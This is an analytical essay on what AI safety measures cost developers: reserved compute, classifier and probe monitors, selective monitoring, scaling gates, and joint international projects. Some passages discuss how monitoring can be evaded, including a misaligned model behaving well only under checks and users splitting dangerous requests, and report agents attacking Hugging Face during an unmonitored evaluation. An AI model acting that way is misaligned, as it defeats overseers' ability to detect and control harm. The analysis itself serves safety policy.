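When one project can't use its chips, developers quickly move them to another. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent. The rise made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter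 of the chips analysed and total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

Reserving a chip for safety research therefore takes it away from other researchers who would use it within days. For the same reason, someone with enough authority has to defend the reserve. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with the influence to argue successfully for its compute, and that the team lost this influence when he left.

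### What counts as safety work

Developers also have a lot of freedom in what they call safety. Most of the Astra-class training that OpenAI ran between 20 July and 6 August, measured by chips, was meant to test improvements in safety and security. This could count as safety work or as the routine work of getting a training system running again. Altman used a loose definition when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI would "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as the newsletter Tech Brew reports.

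Suppose a developer spends 2 per cent of its compute on alignment research, 3 per cent on training that makes its models better behaved and more useful, 4 per cent on monitoring and 1 per cent on securing its systems. It could truthfully report a safety share of 2 per cent or 10 per cent. Outsiders could compare companies much more easily if each reported the four items separately, along with its total compute for the same year.

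Staff numbers have similar problems. Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers mainly to security in August 2026 and had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects by the end of November. Scripps News reports that the company used the six-week delay of its next training run to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment. If the two groups don't overlap and each person costs $1 million a year, the transfers cost $250 million a year, plus the value of the work these people would otherwise have done. If the 100 employees return to their old jobs after six weeks, their part of the staff cost is only about $12 million. A product engineer may also need months to become useful in alignment research, so a short transfer could add little.

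The number of staff transferred into safety also doesn't account for safety staff who leave. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as a person, had left. The Next Web cites an Axios report of further departures in 2026, including the head of ethics and several senior alignment staff. If a company moves 100 people into safety while 40 safety staff resign, it has added only 60, and it may have lost its most experienced safety staff.

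### Classifiers that check requests and answers

Safeguards that run during use are easier to measure. An input classifier checks a request and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic trained on artificial examples based on a written list of rules, or constitution. The system increased inference compute by 23.7 per cent. It also raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. If Anthropic applied the system to all its inference, on which it now spends roughly $16 billion a year, the extra compute would cost $3.8 billion a year.

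A year later Anthropic had greatly reduced the compute that the classifiers needed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. The combined classifier was harder to fool but needed 50 per cent more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a newer version of the combined one. In the final system, the first check is a probe, which reads activations that the main model has already computed. For one open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

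The average cost of checking a request in two stages is:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the first and second checks, and e is the share of requests that reach the second. In the earlier two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of requests. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 per cent, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eightfold saving that matches the paper's figure.

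| System | Compute, compared with the older system | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings did not come from weaker protection. Testers found only one serious weakness in the final system, a lower rate per attempt than in the older one, though one is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

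Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of 2025, but the improvement is smaller against the older system they tested themselves, which refused only 0.073 per cent. Their final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. A developer can also choose a stricter setting, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

The compute figures are relative to the older classifiers, so they don't directly give the overhead on the main model. If the older system still added 23.7 per cent, the final one adds about 0.8 per cent, or roughly $130 million a year instead of $3.8 billion. Even if the true overhead is three times this estimate, research reduced a large alignment tax to a small one.

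OpenAI's monitoring of its research agents has a similar design but costs far more. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated investigators follow up a classifier's warning by examining the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. This probably explains much of the difference in cost. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes.

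### Spending more on a few tasks

Developers can lower the cost of safety by using expensive measures only where they are most needed, such as by sending only suspicious cases to an expensive check. For dangerous tasks, a developer could also use a slower, more heavily vetted model, have several monitors read the result, or ask a person to approve each step. Doing this for every task, rather than for a few, would raise the average cost much more and would probably drive customers away.

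Suppose an ordinary task costs 1 unit of compute and a carefully handled one costs m units. If a share f of the tasks gets the careful treatment, the average cost is:

(1 − f) × 1 + f × m = 1 + f(m − 1)

Handling 1 per cent of tasks at ten times the normal cost raises the total cost by 9 per cent (0.01 × 9 = 0.09). On $16 billion of inference spending, that is about $1.4 billion a year.

| Share of tasks | Cost of a careful task | Overhead | Yearly cost on $16 billion |
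|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 times normal | 9.9% | $1.6 billion |
| 1% | 10 times normal | 9% | $1.4 billion |
| 5% | 10 times normal | 45% | $7.2 billion |
| 1% | 100 times normal | 99% | $15.8 billion |

The formula assumes that dangerous tasks are as long as other tasks. But an AI agent that works for hours uses far more compute than a chatbot answering a question. If the 1 per cent of tasks that need careful treatment each use 20 times as much compute as the others, they account for 17 per cent of total compute. Using ten times the usual compute on them then raises the total by 151 per cent. The developer should therefore set f to the dangerous tasks' share of compute, and keep the dangerous part of a long task as small as possible. For example, an agent could write a program under ordinary monitoring and get the compute-intensive checks only when it asks to install the program on an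 important system.

Applying expensive checks selectively can also reduce what rivals gain by skipping them. Most customers would notice no delay, so they would not switch to a rival to avoid one. Customers whose work triggers the checks, such as biologists and security researchers, still might.

### When the developer can't tell which tasks are dangerous

Careful treatment protects nobody if the developer applies it to the wrong tasks. The share of tasks it must treat depends on how well it can recognise the dangerous ones:

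f = d × r + (1 − d) × a

Here d is the share of tasks that are dangerous, r is the share of those that the developer recognises, and a is the share of harmless tasks that it flags by mistake. Suppose one task in 1,000 is dangerous and careful treatment costs ten times the normal amount.

| Dangerous tasks recognised | Harmless tasks flagged | Share treated carefully | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
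| 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| 99% | 20% | 20% | 181% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 900% |

In the first case the cost is modest, but 92 per cent of the flagged tasks are harmless, and the developer misses a tenth of the dangerous tasks, which get no extra protection. Better treatment of the flagged tasks can't make up for the missed ones. In the last case the developer can't tell dangerous tasks from harmless ones, so it has to treat every task as dangerous.

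OpenAI learned in July 2026 that selective monitoring can miss an attack. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every run that used tools. Agents then attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI was not monitoring. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all inference with tools for Astra.

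Dangerous activity is especially hard to recognize when someone is trying to hide it. A malicious user can divide a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless, and a misaligned model could behave well when it notices extra checks and misbehave elsewhere. Applying expensive checks selectively works best when the danger depends on something the developer controls, such as access to model weights or permission to change a training run. The developer can then check everyone who wants that access or permission, without guessing what they intend.

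### What each kind costs, and whether rivals prevent it

For a developer of Anthropic's size, each per cent of compute costs about $0.4 billion a year. Reserving 1 to 10 per cent for safety research and assigning 100 to 250 staff to it would cost about $0.5 billion to $4.3 billion a year in total.

There is no proof that competition made OpenAI break its Superalignment promise. The company had the chips and promised a share of them, but several sources said it did not deliver that share. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but a company without rivals may also prefer products that earn money. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the attempt failed. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by stressing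 tests of models in development, so they may also have had doubts about more theoretical research.

Anthropic transferred staff to safety even though it expected safety measures to slow its gains relative to competitors. This contradicts the claim that competition deters such spending, at least at the size the company chose. Amodei argues that good safety practices also attract recruits, which may have partly offset the effect of the transfers.

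**Safeguards that run during use** would cost the same developer about $0.2 billion a year with the newer classifiers, or about $4 billion with those of 2025. These totals include lost revenue of $34 million and $255 million respectively, assuming that each refused request loses the company an average request's share of its $67 billion in yearly revenue. Monitoring agents as closely as OpenAI does could cost up to $3.2 billion if it covered all inference.

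Anthropic and OpenAI both run their current safeguards despite competition. Anthropic kept its biological filters strict although rivals advertised more permissive models. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and, according to The Next Web, told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI's decision is the weaker evidence, because after the attack on Hugging Face it had strong legal and commercial reasons to monitor its agents. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

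## Which costs would remain without a rival

If nobody else could build frontier models, a developer could test a model for a year without losing customers to a faster company. It would still have to pay its testers, and people who wanted the model would still have to wait a year for it. Without rivals, a safety measure has no positional cost, which arises because others gain ground, but its absolute cost remains.

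### Dividing the cost of each measure

| Measure | Cost that remains without a rival | Cost that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tests, scaling gates, training pauses | Staff, compute, postponed sales and benefits | Customers and lead lost during the wait |
| Delayed internal use | Slower research | Rivals' progress in the meantime |
| Readable reasoning | Extra compute, slower answers, any ability the model loses | Customers who prefer a cheaper or faster rival |
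| Withheld models | Lost sales and benefits | Customers who buy a rival's model and stay |
| Weight security | Construction, guards, vetting, slower research | Ground lost while research is slower |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Compute, refusals of harmless requests | Customers who move to a more permissive model |
| Reserved compute and staff | Whatever the chips and people would otherwise have produced | The lead that this work would have gained |

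Much of the cost of a long delay is positional, because customers have time to switch to a rival. A monopolist's customers keep paying for the old model, so the company loses only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in. But the public may lose more when a monopolist delays, because customers have no other supplier. When Anthropic held back Mythos, people could still buy GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI. A government project should count the public's loss, while a company has reason to count only its own lost sales.

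Classifier compute is almost entirely an absolute cost, because an answer needs the same check whichever company sells it. The earlier estimate of this cost assumed a 40 per cent share for inference, which Anthropic's prospectus now allows us to refine. The figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) imply that paying customers and free users together used at most about a third of the company's compute in the first half of 2026. With that share and compute spending of $40 billion a year, the classifiers of 2025 would cost about $3.2 billion a year instead of $3.8 billion, and the newer ones about $0.1 billion.

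Most security costs would also remain without a rival. A monopolist would pay as much as Anthropic for isolated clusters and in-house software. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and a monopolist that did the same would lose as much capability research. But it would have a special reason to accept these costs, since a thief who copied its weights could become its first rival.

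Requiring a model to reason in readable text may make it less capable even if its developer has no rivals, because the model may solve some problems better without words. But a developer without rivals could accept that loss where it matters least. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that performance matters less for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for these systems, depending on how much work they had to do. He also warned that the tax could compound if it rose much from one generation of models to the next.

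### A six-month gate in numbers

Suppose a scaling gate holds up a developer of roughly Anthropic's size for six months. The split below rests on these assumptions:

- The gate delays the next release by the full six months.
- The release would add $20 billion a year, half of it from new demand and half from rivals' customers.
- The developer already earns $67 billion a year. Customers who account for 10 per cent of that move to rivals, on average halfway through the gate, and return a year after the release. They are therefore away for 1.25 years.
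- Each dollar of lost revenue costs the developer 85 cents, because Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers used up the other 15 cents in the first half of 2026.
- Two hundred people, at $1 million a year each, work on passing the gate.
- The chips reserved for the delayed run do other useful work.

| Item | Calculation | Absolute | Positional |
|---|---|---|---|
| New demand served late | $10 billion × 0.5 × 0.85 | $4.3 billion | |
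| Rivals' customers won late | $10 billion × 0.5 × 0.85 | | $4.3 billion |
| Existing customers who leave | 10% × $67 billion × 1.25 × 0.85 | | $7.1 billion |
| Staff | 200 × $1 million × 0.5 | $0.1 billion | |
| Total | | $4.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

The gate costs about $16 billion, of which 72 per cent is positional, meaning the developer would not bear it without a rival. The most doubtful assumption in this estimate is the share of existing revenue that the developer would lose.

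| Existing revenue that leaves | Absolute | Positional | Positional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.4 billion | $4.3 billion | 49% |
| 5% | $4.4 billion | $7.8 billion | 64% |
| 10% | $4.4 billion | $11.4 billion | 72% |
| 25% | $4.4 billion | $22.0 billion | 84% |

The last case is extreme but possible. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that five customers brought in roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. Usage-based sales made up about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Customers who pay by usage can cut their spending without cancelling anything.

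The even split of the new revenue is also a guess. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. If so, a new model would mostly take customers from other companies, and more of the cost would be positional.

Rent for computing power over the same six months would exceed the $16 billion of the first estimate. According to a prospectus passage that Hindustan Times quotes, Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. That is about $18.6 billion over six months. The table leaves this out because the company owes the money with or without a gate, but rivals do affect whether it can save some of the rent. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic can cancel one of its SpaceX deals from 2027 with 90 days' notice. A monopolist could give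 up chips during a long gate and lease them again afterwards, while a company with rivals might lose them to a competitor.

A developer of this size could afford the absolute cost, since $4.4 billion is about 3 per cent of the $132 billion that Anthropic held in cash and similar investments at the end of June. The positional cost also includes the progress rivals would make, which has no dollar value in the table. In six months at the recent average rate, they would gain seven points on Epoch AI's index, almost as much as the gap between Anthropic and Meta in September.

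### The case for a joint project

Several writers have proposed that governments remove the positional cost by putting frontier development into a single project. The proposals differ widely, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI", which refers to the European physics laboratory. A shared laboratory would be one more competitor unless governments also stopped everyone else from building frontier models.

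*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most complete monopoly. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a more detailed plan for a coalition of democracies. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The main attraction is a temporary monopoly that would give the developer "breathing space" to slow down as AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Even the ability to pause for a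 few months at a time would be valuable, according to the plan.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments founded in the 1960s to build and own a global satellite network. It considers Intelsat a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes. Intelsat shows that countries can jointly build a valuable technology, but they had much less reason to fear that a partner would seize control than they would with AGI.

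*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a US government project with no commercial rivals. The project could set one list of thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. Technical staff would present a safety case to a board before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use and before giving a model new permissions, and the project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse believes it may not be possible to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models by the time the project is able to train them, and concludes that pauses are "likely to be necessary".

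Such a procedure would be very hard for a company in a close race. Two six-month gates would let rivals gain 14 index points, which in September would have put Anthropic behind every company in the top eight. A monopolist could stop repeatedly without falling behind. Each stop would still have its absolute cost, but the monopolist could wait for a research result that might take years.

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) allows for ten years of careful development under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company uses its own lead for safety. A six-month gate would take up 5 per cent of the ten years, but at least two-thirds of the company's lead. These periods are scenarios, not forecasts.

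No existing project could test the argument. On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched a joint non-profit AI laboratory, and the French presidency valued the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. Anthropic spends about that much on compute in a week or two. The laboratory will study subjects such as simulation and models of the physical world, and its founders don't ask anyone else to stop.

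### Foreign rivals

A national project would remove only domestic rivals. If American developers lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a six-month gate would use up between half and all of the lead. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* similarly assumes that a company whose competitors are one to 12 months behind would tend to proceed, accepting a large risk of AI taking over to win the race.

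Merging the Western developers might even intensify the race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that pooled computing power could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and a larger project could lose time to bureaucracy. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might also find it politically harder to stop when they most needed to.

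Forethought's 2026 plan is meant to reduce the pressure from abroad in two ways. First, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, so that it could slow down later. Second, it would offer countries that stopped training frontier models a share of the project, cheap but restricted access to its models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade.

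Under the plan, the larger runs would bring dangerous capabilities sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop. Whether the offer to outsiders works depends mostly on China. The plan would encourage China to join but leaves it out of the founding group, on the assumption that the United States would not accept China as a founder. If China kept training, much of the positional cost would remain.

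Mowshowitz thinks this danger is manageable because the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as chip controls, and a large enough lead to take precautions. If he is right, a national project could take the time for some gates, but individual American companies would also have less to fear from China.

### Political deadlines

Governments can hurry a project for reasons of their own. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who thinks this way may want a result before an election or a summit. Forethought estimates that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and politicians who approved that much money would probably want visible results.

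Governments can also stop a model abruptly. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) attributes the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June to an administration that favours immediate effects and domestic concerns. Political control can therefore produce caution, but not necessarily the steady caution that a long test requires.

Proponents would limit political pressure with voting rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the project's board of technical experts legal authority over training runs. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions, such as those on alignment targets, the release of weights and deployment, would need two-thirds of all votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If starting a larger training run counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could approve it alone. A plan that relies on scaling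 gates should therefore treat starting a larger run as a major decision.

### A more valuable target for thieves

A single project would have fewer systems to protect, and more money and government help to do it. But thieves would know where to find the best model, and Forethought, in a 2024 analysis, expects them to attack harder and perhaps earlier. A very large project might also have more employees and buildings to secure than several smaller ones combined.

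If two companies each face a 20 per cent yearly risk of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is 36 per cent, as calculated earlier. Suppose a joint project halves the chance that a serious attack succeeds, to 10 per cent. With one attack a year, its yearly risk is also 10 per cent, much lower than the two companies' combined risk. The yearly risk rises to 34 per cent with four independent attacks and 41 per cent with five, so more frequent attacks could cancel the benefit of better security.

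Forethought's 2026 plan would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. This would make it hard for a thief, or for one member, to use a stored copy. It would protect the weights less while the model is running, because a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. The 2024 analysis concludes that merging projects would protect weights more reliably against weaker thieves than against China, which has the most skill and would have the strongest motive to steal them.

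### No reward for being the safer supplier

Competition also gives developers some reasons to be careful. They can examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and win customers who value a safer model and can recognise one. A monopoly removes these reasons. Amodei's "race to the top" would lose its main mechanism, because recruits could no longer turn down a less responsible company and tell it why. Fewer people outside the monopoly would have the expertise to expose its mistakes.

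Hastings-Woodhouse would replace some of this scrutiny with an internal audit team, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and protected ways for staff to object. Forethought's 2024 analysis suggests that private companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would preserve some choice for customers. But it points out that a powerful project could abandon these arrangements, whereas companies have to respond to competition to survive.

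The same analysis tentatively concludes that a single Western project would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power that a small group might seize permanent control. Forethought's 2026 plan tentatively favours an international project, partly because several governments would restrain one another, though its author lists concentrated power and poor decision-making among his main doubts.

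Regulation could remove much of the positional cost without a merger. If the law made every American developer wait under the same conditions, none would fall behind another by waiting, and customers could still choose the safer supplier. The developers would still have foreign rivals, as a national project would. Freedom Bunker quotes another objection, from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, that Amodei's proposed speed limit does nothing to align the officials who would enforce it. This objection is stronger against a joint project, because governments would build the models as well as set the rules.
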